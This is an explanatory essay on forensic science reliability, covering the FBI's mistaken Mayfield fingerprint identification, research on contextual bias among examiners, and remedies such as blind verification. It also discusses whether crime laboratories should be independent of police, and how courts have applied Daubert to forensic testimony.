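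FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, chose John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who was working on contract. Massey knew Green had declared a match, and on 19 March he agreed. Wieners agreed too, although the upper left part of the latent print contained distinct details that did not fit Mayfield's finger. Wieners later said this area had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed the area to a separate touch. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed mismatches, but neither had time to finish the comparison.

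The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. Agents found nothing that tied him to the bombings and no sign of recent foreign travel. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, they began to favour the theory that he had touched the bag in the United States before somebody took it to Europe. They interpreted the other evidence to fit the fingerprint identification and did not ask whether the identification was wrong.

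On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Within two days the FBI Laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" in the match, before it had learned why the Spanish examiners disagreed. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the identification. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities, but also differences they could not reconcile, including in the upper left area. Wieners left expecting them to change their minds. Spanish officials later denied that anyone at the meeting had agreed with him.

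Reporters then began asking about an American suspect, and on 6 May the FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness, someone a court may detain to secure testimony. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed fingerprint expert, testified on 19 May that the print was Mayfield's. That day the Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from the right middle finger of Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Daoud's finger also fitted the upper left area. The judge released Mayfield to home detention the next day, after two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew the identification on 24 May and declared the print to be of no value. In July it identified the same print as Daoud's.

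### What the Inspector General blamed

The Inspector General separately considered whether the error arose because the two men's prints were unusually alike, because examiners used circular reasoning, or because they were prejudiced against a Muslim suspect, and reached a different conclusion about each. Accounts of the case often merge these three explanations.

Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints really were similar. Green had charted 15 points where ridges in the latent print seemed to end or split as they did on Mayfield's finger, and other FBI examiners later used ten of those points to identify Daoud. The ten points had similar positions on both men's fingers, with the same number of ridges between them, whereas published examples of lookalike prints had reached only eight or nine. The agreement was still imperfect, as the examiners had failed to determine correctly whether the ridge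 ended or split at seven of the ten points.

As with other close non-matches, the database search in the Mayfield case made it much more likely that the FBI would find a very similar print from the wrong person. A member of the panel that reviewed the case for the FBI had spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, all but one of which came from computer searches.

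The resemblance does not explain the other five points. Daoud's finger had no such features, and the corresponding spots in the latent print were blurred or ambiguous. The Inspector General concluded that the examiners saw features there because Mayfield's print had them. This reasoning is circular because the examiner uses the known print to interpret the latent print, then counts the resulting agreement as evidence of a match.

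The database search left a record of the seven features Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. None of the five false points was among them. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of the seven, making them more consistent with it. His original reading was right in four of those five cases.

Green and Wieners also relied on tiny details, such as pores and the shapes of ridge edges, which examiners call Level 3 details. None of these corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. Wieners had been especially impressed by a pair of small dots, but most of Mayfield's known prints did not show them. He blamed the error on Level 3 details.

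The examiners also explained away too many differences. FBI policy barred an identification if even one difference had no valid explanation. Each of the examiners' explanations was plausible on its own, but the identification could be right only if they were all true. If there had been five independent explanations, each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would have been 33 percent.

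Mayfield's religion did not cause the original identification. When Green decided that the prints matched, he knew only an FBI number and which finger it was. The records he then requested gave Mayfield's name, old arrest and military fingerprinting, but not his religion. The FBI learned that Mayfield was Muslim only after Massey verified the match.

By the time the Spanish police objected, however, the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. Wieners admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in washing machine advertisements, the laboratory might have been more sceptical and caught the error. The Inspector General concluded that Mayfield's background probably contributed to the failure to reconsider the match, but that the similarity between the prints and the laboratory's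 faith in its own examiners mattered more.

### Whether knowing the first answer misled the others

The FBI had already held its own review, which Stacey (2005) described in *Report on the Erroneous Fingerprint Individualization in the Madrid Train Bombing Case*. Seven fingerprint experts met for two days in June 2004. Several blamed the error on the pressure of a famous case and said that knowledge of Green's conclusion had tainted the later examinations.

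The Inspector General did not find enough evidence for either claim. Green had been under the same pressure when he searched at least seven other prints from the Madrid investigation, and he identified none of them. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning. Moses made the same mistake even though he did not work for the FBI and had no colleagues there to please.

Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than the Inspector General suggested. He was independent of the FBI, but he knew its conclusion. In a later talk about the case, he described the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His error shows that an examiner could make the mistake without loyalty to the FBI, but it does not show that knowing the FBI's conclusion was harmless. Wieners said that his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review.

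The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's answer, and they rejected it. But other information may have made them doubt it, since the other suspects were local Moroccans and an American seemed out of place. Everyone who compared the two prints knew either the FBI's answer or something about the case, so the Mayfield error alone cannot show how much such knowledge affects examiners, and an experiment is needed to measure the effect.

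### Giving examiners their own old cases

The psychologist Itiel Dror designed an experiment on contextual bias with David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory. Charlton was certain that examiners would not change their conclusions and urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within a year, without being told when. For each expert, the researchers secretly took from the archives a pair of prints that the expert had called a match in a real case in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

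A colleague then handed each expert the pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and told the expert to ignore this and judge only the prints. One of the five again called the pair a match. Three now said the prints came from different people, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people are too few to measure how common the effect is. If four in five change their minds, the true share could be from about 28 to 99 percent. The study also had no comparison group that saw old cases again without a misleading story, and examiners sometimes change their minds without one. When the FBI retested fingerprint examiners, they changed about one in ten of their identifications, mostly to inconclusive. If each of Dror's five experts had a one in ten chance of changing, four or more would do so in about one of every 2,200 experiments. Ordinary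 inconsistency is therefore a poor explanation for the result, unless the old cases were much harder than the prints in the FBI study.

A better objection is that the context was extreme, as Dror and colleagues acknowledged. Examiners seldom hear that a pair of prints is a notorious mistake, and someone who believed it had good reason to expect differences. The story also pushed experts away from a correct match, so the experiment did not show that a story could make them identify an innocent person.

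### A more ordinary story

In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton used information that examiners might hear in real cases. Slides published by the National Academies present this second experiment as an answer to complaints that the first was too small and its story too unusual. Six experts each received eight pairs of prints, unaware that they had judged them before. For four of the pairs, they also received misleading information, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime.

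The experts changed their earlier conclusions in six of the 48 comparisons. Two experts never changed a conclusion, and one did so three times, according to The Scotsman. Four of the six changes occurred in the 24 comparisons that came with misleading information and two in the 24 that came without it, though the newspaper attributed the changes to that information.

That difference is too small to establish an effect. If the stories had made no difference, chance alone would have put at least four of the six changes in the misleading group about one time in three. The experiment is better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that ordinary case information biases them. The changes were concentrated in difficult comparisons.

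Hall and Player (2008), in *Will the Introduction of an Emotional Context Affect Fingerprint Analysis and Decision-Making?*, found no significant effect in a larger group. They gave 70 fingerprint experts the same poor-quality print and told half that it came from a murder and half that it came from a forgery. Some experts felt that the murder story had affected them, but the two groups reached similar conclusions. This is evidence against the idea that any dramatic story will sway an expert. But unlike a confession, a murder does not suggest that the suspect is guilty, so the two experiments tested different things.

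*Cognitive Bias Research in Forensic Science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2019) reviewed 29 studies from several forensic disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime affected conclusions in nine of the 11 studies that tested it, and knowing an earlier examiner's decision affected them in all four studies that tested it. These counts do not measure the size of the effects, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

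Contextual bias may also affect forensic work other than matching. Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias* describes a 2021 study in which specialists examined the same digital evidence with different background stories. The stories influenced what they found, but the specialists also disagreed a good deal with one another.

Most of this evidence concerns difficult comparisons. In an earlier experiment that Dror and colleagues describe, emotional stories made university students more likely to see a match when prints were unclear, but had little effect when the answer was obvious. There is good reason to think context can sway experts on borderline prints, but little evidence that it leads them to misjudge clear ones. But borderline comparisons are common in casework, especially when the known print comes from a database search.

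### How the known print changes what examiners see

The record of the Mayfield case shows one examiner revising his observations. Scientists at the FBI and Noblis later studied this behaviour in 170 examiners. In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison* (2015), Ulery and colleagues asked the examiners to mark the features of a latent print, then showed them the known print and let them revise their marks.

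Examiners added or deleted features in about 90 percent of the comparisons they called identifications. Every examiner revised some marks. Examiners made changes less often when they excluded the known print or called the comparison inconclusive. In the study's only false identification, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the known print.

Revision is sometimes justified. A clear known print can draw attention to a real feature that the examiner missed in a smudged one, and most of the identifications in the study were correct. But real and imagined features look the same in the final chart, and a jury that sees 15 matching points cannot tell which ones the examiner saw before looking at the known print and which ones the known print suggested.

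### Documenting the questioned print first

The simplest remedy is to make the examiner record the features of the questioned print before seeing any known print. Dror and several co-authors developed this in 2015 into a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. After seeing the known sample, the examiner must record any change to the original observations and may revise them only within limits.

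The FBI adopted a version of this rule after the Inspector General recommended it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) reports that examiners must mark the latent print on one photograph before the comparison. If they later rely on an unmarked feature, they must record it on a second photograph. For difficult identifications, they must also write down how they explain any differences.

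Such a record would have shown that Green altered five of his seven original points, but it would not have stopped him from altering them. The FBI's rules do not require examiners to give less weight to features they add later, although its training materials warn them to be cautious. The evidence for this remedy is therefore indirect. Keeping a record clearly makes circular reasoning easier to detect, but the case and the marking study do not show how many false identifications it prevents.

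### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. The FBI tried preparing packages with decoy prints so that verifiers could not assume a match, but found this too time-consuming. It decided instead to require blind verification when a case produced a single conclusion of a given type, such as one identification, because nothing else in such a case would support a mistaken match. Some exclusions and inconclusive results also undergo blind verification, so the verifier cannot assume the first examiner declared a match.

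In the FBI's blind verification, a supervisor chooses a verifier from a different team and supplies an unmarked photograph instead of the database's search screen. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion. For other identifications, the FBI still uses ordinary verification, in which the second examiner knows that conclusion.

The laboratory's culture seems to have changed. Wieners became unit chief in 2001, and by the time of the original inquiry he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Every examiner interviewed for the follow-up review had been involved in at least a few disagreements. Interviews can't show whether the laboratory makes fewer errors, but verification is unlikely to catch many errors if verifiers never disagree with examiners.

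The FBI also reviewed identifications made between June 1999 and September 2004 from a single latent print and a database search. Examiners blindly rechecked 174 of them and confirmed every one. If the second examiners were always right, the upper confidence bound on the share of wrong identifications would be 1.7 percent. But they were not checking against ground truth, and could have repeated a mistake caused by a close resemblance between prints.

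Blind verification removes the influence of a colleague's answer, but its main limit is that it can't remove the resemblance between two prints. It would probably have caught the false identifications in the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study, but Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the latent print, and a blind verifier might have made the same mistake.

As another safeguard after the Mayfield error, the Department of Justice began sending the laboratory the names of prisoners due for execution, so that it could recheck any fingerprint work in their cases. By February 2008 the laboratory had searched 347 names, found 11 cases in which it had examined prints, and confirmed its conclusions in all of them. The checks then stopped because the employee who sent the names went on leave and nobody took over the task.

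### Case managers and line-ups

A case manager, like those in Houston, receives information from investigators and gives the examiner only what the comparison requires. The manager is meant to withhold confessions, criminal records and police officers' opinions, but not information about how a print was made. The examiner needs to know what surface the print was on and how technicians developed it, because both can distort the ridges.

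In the Mayfield case, information flowed in nearly the opposite way. On 16 March Wieners asked for details of the surface and the processing method. According to the Inspector General, Spain's reply reached the FBI's counterterrorism division, which apparently never forwarded it to the laboratory. Yet the examiners learned about Mayfield's religion and his client. A case manager could not have prevented the original identification, because Green made it without that information, but might have made the laboratory more willing to reconsider it in April.

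Background information can help examiners reach the right answer, as some of them argue, but it also causes jurors to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a confession persuades an examiner to call a doubtful print an identification. The jury then hears about the confession and the identification as if each independently supported the other. If the confession is false, it has also led the examiner to a wrong identification.

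An examiner who receives only the suspect's sample can easily guess whom the police suspect. In a line-up, the examiner instead receives several known samples, most of them from people known to be innocent, and does not know which is the suspect's. If the examiner wrongly picks one of six equally similar samples, the chance that it belongs to an innocent suspect is one in six. Picking any of the other five reveals the mistake, because the laboratory knows those people were not the source.

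In *Procedural Bias in Forensic Science Examinations of Human Hair*, Miller (1987) had 14 students trained in hair comparison examine samples using two methods. They made errors about 30 percent of the time when they received a single suspect's hair and about 4 percent of the time when they received a line-up. But the sample was small, and practising examiners might have done better with either method.

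The other samples must also resemble the questioned sample about as closely as the suspect's does. Green's search had given him 20 candidates, none of whom had left the print, and he still picked one. Adding five random fingerprints to Mayfield's would have offered little protection, because his would have stood out as the closest. A laboratory using line-ups for database searches would have to fill them with other close non-matches, which would take more work and could produce more inconclusive answers.

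## Laboratory independence from police and prosecutors

In most American forensic laboratories, examiners work for law enforcement, even if a case manager keeps detectives' theories from them. Critics argue that a laboratory run or funded by one side will tend to make mistakes that favour that side. The evidence is mostly case studies and survey data, and nobody has run a controlled comparison of error rates at police-run and independent laboratories.

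### How an employer could influence results

A police chief who controls a laboratory's budget can reward results that help detectives. Promotions may also favor such results, because managers hear from detectives when a result damages a case but rarely hear from defendants. Examiners who share a building with detectives also pick up facts about suspects that could bias their comparisons. The experiments on contextual bias support only this last concern, and the other two are plausible inferences from incentives.

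Some laboratories also have a financial interest in convictions. North Carolina courts charge defendants $600 for the state crime laboratory's work on their case, but only if they are convicted. That is close to the $620 that the average public laboratory spent per request in 2020. A federal census found that 34 percent of public laboratories received fees for their services that year and 20 percent received money from seized assets, though many of the fees may not depend on a conviction. One identification hardly changes a laboratory's income, so fees that do depend on convictions seem more likely to affect its general attitude than to affect any single result.

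Moving a laboratory out of a police department changes who sets its budget and promotes its staff, but does not automatically change what examiners know about a case. An independent laboratory could still give its examiners the whole police file. The FBI Laboratory remained part of the Department of Justice when it introduced blind verification after the Mayfield error.

### The 2009 recommendation

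In the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, the National Research Council proposed that Congress pay state and local governments to remove every public forensic laboratory from the administrative control of police and prosecutors. The council argued that examiners in a law enforcement setting sometimes face pressure to sacrifice proper method for speed, and that laboratories should serve defendants as well as the police.

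The money was to come from a new National Institute of Forensic Science, but Congress never created it, so cities and states that wanted independent laboratories had to set them up on their own. A few already had them. Virginia's and Alabama's state laboratories have been independent for decades, according to an opinion article in The Hill.

Most public crime laboratories remain divisions of law enforcement agencies. In the questionnaire for its *2020 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked each laboratory whether it reported to a law enforcement agency, a forensic science department, a prosecutor's office or some other body. The census covered 326 laboratories and laboratory systems, but its tables on accreditation, proficiency testing and case review group them by size and level of government, so readers can't compare police-run laboratories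 with independent ones on these practices. The bureau planned to collect the next data during 2025, according to its *2024 Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (2025).

### Houston

Houston separated its laboratory from the police after a scandal. Errors at the old police laboratory contributed to the wrongful convictions of four men, who together spent more than 50 years in prison. One of them, George Rodriguez, settled a civil rights suit for $3.1 million after a jury awarded him $5 million.

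In 2014 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a nonprofit local government corporation created by the city, took over the police department's crime laboratory, crime scene unit and part of its identification division. The center has a nine-member board, according to WebsEdge's *An Independent Crime Lab in Houston*. Members have included retired judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, scientists and people who had been wrongly convicted. This makes it hard for any single agency to dictate the laboratory's priorities, although the center still depends on the city for money.

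WebsEdge, which makes promotional films, credits the new laboratory with working faster and eliminating backlogs, but neither shows that its results are more accurate. Houston's blind tests are better evidence of accuracy, though there are no equivalent tests from the old police laboratory to compare them with. The city also changed the laboratory's management and quality control at about the same time as its ownership, so any improvement could have come from those changes.

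### Washington, DC

Washington's Department of Forensic Sciences, which opened in 2012, was also independent of the police by law. The city had discussed such an agency for years, and a failure in calibrating breath-alcohol tests strengthened the case for it, according to Government Technology's *DC Crime Lab*.

The laboratory's firearms unit reported that one gun had fired cartridge cases found at two murder scenes in 2015. Examiners hired by prosecutors disagreed. In 2021 an expert panel concluded that the laboratory had erred and had then refused to acknowledge the error, according to NCJA's *After Two Years, D.C.’s Troubled Crime Lab Back in Business*.

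ANAB, the private body that accredited the laboratory, suspended its accreditation on 2 April 2021. It told the director that it had credible evidence that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information" from its assessors (ANAB, 2021). The suspension, which covered DNA, drugs and fingerprints as well as firearms, became a full withdrawal a month later. The biology and chemistry units regained accreditation in late 2023 (WTOP, *DC crime lab appears to regain partial accreditation*, 2023), and the fingerprint unit followed in January 2025 (WTOP, *Another unit of DC’s long-troubled crime lab has been cleared to work*, 2025). Fox 5 DC's *DC's crime lab regains accreditations* reports that the whole laboratory is now accredited again.

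Independence from the police did not prevent the error or its concealment. Laboratory managers may resist admitting a mistake to protect the laboratory's reputation, whoever employs them. Rhode Island's crime laboratory, where three examiners agreed on a false identification, is at a state university.

Accreditation did not expose the problem either. ANAB (2020) had issued the Washington laboratory's latest certificate, which covered firearms work, six months before the suspension. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB WebEx Board Meeting Minutes* (2021) record that ANAB had also reviewed the firearms unit at the laboratory's request. The evidence that led to the suspension came from an outside audit of selected cases. Accreditors mainly check whether a laboratory has sound procedures and follows them, and they depend heavily on the records it shows them. Since 90 percent of public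 laboratories had some accreditation in 2020, accreditation is little evidence that a particular laboratory is accurate.

The US Attorney's Office, which prosecutes most serious crimes in Washington, was the laboratory's main customer. According to Washington City Paper, federal prosecutors also used their influence to start a series of investigations and bypassed the oversight procedures in city law. The mayor warned that an independent laboratory might not be viable if one customer had so much power over its workload and accreditation. A lawyer at the city's Public Defender Service also called this power a structural problem.

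Both complaints can be right, because the prosecutors exposed a serious error that the laboratory would not admit and also showed that they could halt its work. Fox 5 DC attributes the loss of accreditation to weak legislation, a lack of resources and the prosecutors' decision to act outside the oversight system, but leaves out the laboratory's concealment of the error. Washington needed someone outside the laboratory with the power to reopen its cases, ideally someone who was not a party to the trials.

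### England and Wales

England and Wales moved towards a commercial market for forensic services. The Forensic Science Service, a government-owned company that did much of the laboratory work for police forces, was losing about £2 million a month when the government decided to shut it, and it closed in 2012. Police forces now buy tests from private companies and do other work, including most fingerprint comparison, in their own laboratories.

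Private ownership removes a laboratory from police management, but the police are still its main customer and can switch to another supplier. The laboratory also has to make money. In 2017 investigators discovered that staff at Randox Testing Services, a private laboratory in Manchester, had manipulated toxicology data, and police had to review about 10,000 cases. Key Forensic Services, another supplier, collapsed financially in 2018.

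Parliament responded to concerns about quality with a 2021 law that lets the Forensic Science Regulator investigate both police and private laboratories and stop them from doing work that puts justice at risk. The regulator's statutory code took effect in October 2023. The law separates oversight of laboratories from their ownership, which Washington had failed to do effectively.

In June 2025 a commission set up by a cross-party group of members of Parliament said forensic science in England and Wales was in a "graveyard spiral" and criticized the growing reliance on police laboratories. In January 2026 the government proposed a National Police Service with a central role in forensics. That could reduce differences between local forces, but it would keep much of the work under police control.

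### The case for laboratories close to investigators

Keeping laboratories with the police has practical advantages. Officers can deliver evidence more easily to their own building, and legislators find it easier to fund an established police department than a small new agency. However, the law professor Sandra Guerra Thompson, whose argument Beety (2015) reviews, expects independent laboratories to have better funding opportunities and less bias.

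*Potential Unintended Consequences of the Movement Toward Forensic Laboratory Independence* makes the more serious objection that the 2009 recommendation focused almost entirely on errors that harm innocent people, rather than on "errors of impunity", in which guilty people escape punishment. If separation slows the exchange of evidence and information, more violent offenders may remain free.

The paper's main examples are rape kits and cartridge cases. A survey in 2002 and 2003 found nearly 170,000 rape kits that police had never sent to a laboratory. For cartridge cases, the researchers studied 19 sites that used the national database linking guns to crimes. At the median site, 101 days passed between the more recent of two linked shootings and the laboratory's confirmation of the link. The link helped identify a suspect in fewer than 10 percent of 65 cases with such a link.

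These delays are serious, but they occurred when most laboratories belonged to law enforcement agencies. Working for the same organization therefore did not guarantee good communication, and the delays are not evidence that separation would make it worse. The paper's more direct evidence comes from interviews with homicide detectives in a city with a well-regarded independent laboratory. They said they often did not request firearms tests because the laboratory was so unresponsive. That is one set of interviews, and the researchers describe their prediction of harm as speculation.

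Agencies can address slow communication without putting examiners under police command. A written agreement could set deadlines for returning evidence, and a case manager could discuss priorities with detectives. UT News' *It's Time for an Independent Crime Lab in Austin* (2017) argues for separation but acknowledges that an independent laboratory still needs enough money, enough staff and proper oversight.

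### What a fair comparison would require

Comparing a laboratory's results before and after it becomes independent can be misleading, because cities often make the change after a scandal. Results might improve just because the worst employees have left or the city has spent more money. Counting known errors also favours laboratories that nobody investigates. Outsiders discovered the failures in Detroit's police laboratory only because the police chief asked the state police, another law enforcement agency, to inspect it.

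A better study would send the same kinds of blind tests to many independent laboratories and many police laboratories. Suppose independent laboratories falsely identified 1 percent of different-source pairs and police laboratories 2 percent, counting inconclusive answers in the denominator. Researchers would need about 2,300 different-source comparisons from each type of laboratory to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, even if every comparison were statistically independent. Houston's published blind tests of firearm examiners included 143 different-source comparisons in five and a half years. Only 11 percent of public laboratories used any blind tests in 2020, so the data for such a study do not yet exist.

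Making laboratories independent of police and prosecutors is reasonable on grounds of fairness, since defendants need to trust the laboratory too. But there is little basis for predicting how much it would reduce errors. More direct evidence supports blind testing and controls on case information, and a police laboratory can adopt both without waiting for a new institution.

### Who should judge the methods

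Even a neutral laboratory may use an unreliable method, so the independence of the people who decide whether a method works is a separate issue. PCAST wanted NIST to evaluate each method's foundational validity because NIST had no stake in the outcome.

In 2009 the National Research Council considered NIST for the larger job of governing the whole field, and rejected it partly because its ties to forensic practitioners were limited. Limited ties are less of a problem for an evaluator, and may even be an advantage. The council also ruled out the Department of Justice, whose main mission is to enforce the law. Redle, a prosecutor, told the Senate that many of the council's recommendations could be carried out through the Department of Justice, existing accreditors and, to a lesser degree, NIST.

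The Department of Justice and the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2013. Its members, who included scientists, judges, laboratory directors, prosecutors and defence lawyers, advised the attorney general. In April 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions declined to renew the commission, and the department moved the work in-house under a former prosecutor. Four years later the department published a rebuttal of PCAST, in which it assessed methods that its own examiners used and its own prosecutors relied on.

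NIST has continued as an outside evaluator through its scientific foundation reviews, which include reviews of bite marks, digital evidence and DNA mixtures. In its 2021 draft on DNA mixtures, NIST concluded that laboratories had not made enough test data public for outsiders to assess how reliable their work was. Independent evaluators still need data from the laboratories, which have a stake in the results. NIST also can't force a laboratory to stop using a method or a court to exclude it.

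### Money for research

The National Research Council warned in 2009 that federal grants for academic research often required cooperation with law enforcement, which could discourage researchers from asking basic questions about whether a method worked. PCAST estimated federal funding for outside research at only $13.5 million a year, less than 1 percent of the roughly $2 billion that public crime laboratories had in their budgets in 2020. Only 13 percent of those laboratories had resources devoted mainly to research.

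Funding for forensic research has since become less secure. Alicia Carriquiry told Undark that federal funders cancelled grants for research on firearm comparison in 2024, and the magazine reported in March 2026 that other funding for forensic research had shrunk or ended. Carriquiry has led CSAFE, a centre that depended on federal grants, so she has both direct knowledge of the funding and a stake in it. Such cuts leave more of the research to organizations with their own money and access to examiners, especially the FBI.

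## How judges applied Daubert and the 2023 change to Rule 702

Judges can refuse to let a jury hear evidence based on an untested forensic method, but they can't make a laboratory test it. Since 1993, the Supreme Court and the committees that write the federal rules have given judges more responsibility for questioning forensic examiners, which judges have exercised unevenly.

### From general acceptance to reliability

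Under Frye, a judge asked whether specialists accepted a method, so firearm examiners could in effect vouch for firearm examiners. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that rule in federal courts. Judges now had to decide for themselves whether scientific testimony was reliable, and the Court suggested five questions:

- Can researchers test the method, and have they done so?
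- Have other scientists reviewed the research, and has a journal published it?
- How often is the method wrong?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do the relevant specialists generally accept it?

No single answer decides the matter, and a judge may consider other questions too.

In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court held that an appeals court may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert testimony only for "abuse of discretion", meaning that the ruling was unreasonable or applied the wrong legal test. Two judges can therefore read the same firearms studies, reach opposite conclusions and both be upheld. The Court also allowed judges to reject an opinion when the "analytical gap" between the data and the expert's conclusion is too wide.

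In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Supreme Court required judges to check the reliability of testimony from technical experts as well as scientists. According to the National Academies, the Court has never directly said which questions a judge should ask about a nonscientific method.

All three cases were civil suits by people who blamed a company's product for an injury or illness. In Joiner and Kumho Tire, the Supreme Court upheld trial judges who had excluded the plaintiffs' experts. The same federal rule governs experts called by prosecutors. States set their own rules, and Maryland kept a version of Frye until 2020.

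### How handwriting comparison survived Daubert

A document examiner compares a questioned note or signature with samples of a known person's writing and judges whether that person wrote both. In United States v. Starzecpyzel (1995), a federal judge in New York found that document examination, despite its journals and certification programme, did not qualify as scientific knowledge under Daubert. Because it was not science, the judge treated it as a technical skill exempt from Daubert's test for scientific evidence and admitted the testimony.

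Kumho Tire should have closed that loophole four years later, but appeals courts continued to treat the technical label as a reason for leniency. In United States v. Mallory (2018), one court conceded that handwriting analysis might lack the "empirical" support of scientific fields. It upheld the testimony anyway, reasoning that examiners notice details in loops and dotted i's that other people miss. In United States v. Foust (2021), another court found that the testimony fell short on standards, peer review and error rate, but upheld the trial judge's decision to admit it, relying largely on the long and widespread acceptance of handwriting comparison.

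Neither reason shows that examiners reach the right answer. A person can notice many details and draw the wrong conclusion from them, as the dentists did in Ray Krone's case. A judge applying Frye would have considered long acceptance, and much of that acceptance came from courts citing one another. The National Academies point out that both courts relied on decisions from before the critical reports of 2009 and 2016.

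Researchers can test handwriting examiners the same way they test firearm examiners. A 2022 study funded by the FBI found that examiners with less than two years of formal training made more errors than better-trained examiners and were more likely to give definite answers.

Some judges were stricter. In United States v. Johnsted (2013), a federal judge in Wisconsin excluded a comparison of hand printing because nobody had shown in reliable blind studies that examiners could tell the normal variation in one person's writing from a difference between two people. A New York judge excluded handwriting testimony from a civil suit in 2016 for similar reasons. Other judges let examiners point out similarities but not name the writer. This compromise limits the testimony to features jurors can see for themselves, but jurors still don't know how many other people write the same way.

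Judges have also avoided ruling on reliability by calling it a matter of "weight" (how much the jury should trust testimony) instead of admissibility (whether the jury should hear it). A judge with doubts can then leave them to cross-examination, which can't reveal an error rate that nobody has measured. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida used this reasoning to admit a fingerprint witness's testimony after finding the witness "barely" qualified.

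### Limits on firearms testimony

In 2005 a federal judge in Massachusetts became the first to bar an examiner from claiming that cartridge cases came from one gun "to the exclusion of every other firearm in the world". The law professor Brandon Garrett counted 37 cases between 2005 and 2022 in which judges limited firearms testimony, according to *Abruquah and the Uncertain Future of Forensic Feature-Comparison Evidence* (Stuckey, 2025).

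That is about two cases a year in the whole country. It isn't a rate, because judges seldom write an opinion when nobody challenges an examiner, so nobody knows how many cases to divide by. The count also covers only firearms, so it can't show whether judges are more lenient with prosecutors' experts than with experts in civil suits. Nor does the total show what changed after PCAST's 2016 report, but the rulings themselves suggest that the limits became stricter. The National Academies describe these examples:

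| Ruling | What the examiner could tell the jury |
|---|---|
| United States v. Natson (2007) | A match with a "100% degree of certainty" |
| United States v. Diaz (2007) | A match to a "reasonable degree of certainty in the ballistics field" |
| United States v. Glynn (2008) | The gun was "more likely than not" the source |
| United States v. Shipp (2019) | The marks were consistent with the gun having fired the items |
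| United States v. Tibbs (2019) | The gun "cannot be excluded" as the source |
| United States v. Adams (2020) | Only the class characteristics that the items shared |

The wording in Glynn, that a gun was more likely than not the source, claims more than a comparison alone can establish, because that probability also depends on the other evidence. In the first Ames study, an identification was about 98 times as likely when the gun was the source as when it was not. If the other evidence gave a 1 percent chance that the gun was the source, an identification would raise that chance to just under 50 percent.

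In Tibbs, a local trial judge in Washington, D.C., heard evidence over several days. He found that design problems limited the usefulness of the existing studies, and that reliable methods supported no statement stronger than "cannot be excluded". In Shipp, a federal judge in New York barred the examiner from expressing any degree of certainty. Such scrutiny can also work against defendants. In 2020 a Wisconsin judge cited Tibbs when excluding a defence expert who would have testified that a mark on a car did not come from a bullet.

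In United States v. Cloud (2021), a federal judge in Washington State decided to instruct jurors on error rates if the examiner went beyond saying that the gun could not be excluded. The judge would tell them that only three studies met minimum design standards, and that the upper limits for the false positive rate in those studies were 1 in 46, 1 in 200 and 1 in 67. The first figure is PCAST's bound, which excludes inconclusive answers, but the quoted instruction does not show how they were counted for the other two. Even so, these jurors would have had figures for the error rate to consider, unlike jurors who heard only "consistent with".

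Federal appeals courts upheld the admission of firearms testimony in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 case, the court cited the trial judge's discretion.

### Abruquah v. State

In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), an opinion by Chief Justice Fader, Maryland's highest court went further than any other state supreme court. The case concerned the murder of Ivan Aguirre-Herrera, who was shot five times and found dead in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Abruquah told police he owned two guns, which they found hidden in the basement ceiling. A county firearms examiner ruled out one, a Glock pistol, and testified that the other, a Taurus revolver, had fired four bullets and a fragment from the scene. A jailhouse informant also said that Abruquah had confessed.

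The trial judge had barred the examiner from claiming practical or scientific certainty but let him call the result an identification. While Abruquah's appeal was pending, Maryland replaced its version of Frye with Daubert's five questions and added five more. These included whether the expert had drawn an unfounded conclusion from an accepted premise and whether he or she had considered obvious alternative explanations. The trial judge reconsidered the testimony under all ten questions and admitted it again.

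The state supreme court reversed the decision by four votes to three in June 2023 and ordered a new trial. The majority accepted that the method could reliably show whether marks on a bullet were consistent with those from a particular gun. But it found an analytical gap between that and the unqualified statement that the gun had fired the bullet. According to Stuckey, the majority thought six of the ten questions favoured exclusion, three favoured admission and general acceptance was neutral. The majority would not let examiners alone settle general acceptance, since they earn their living from the method.

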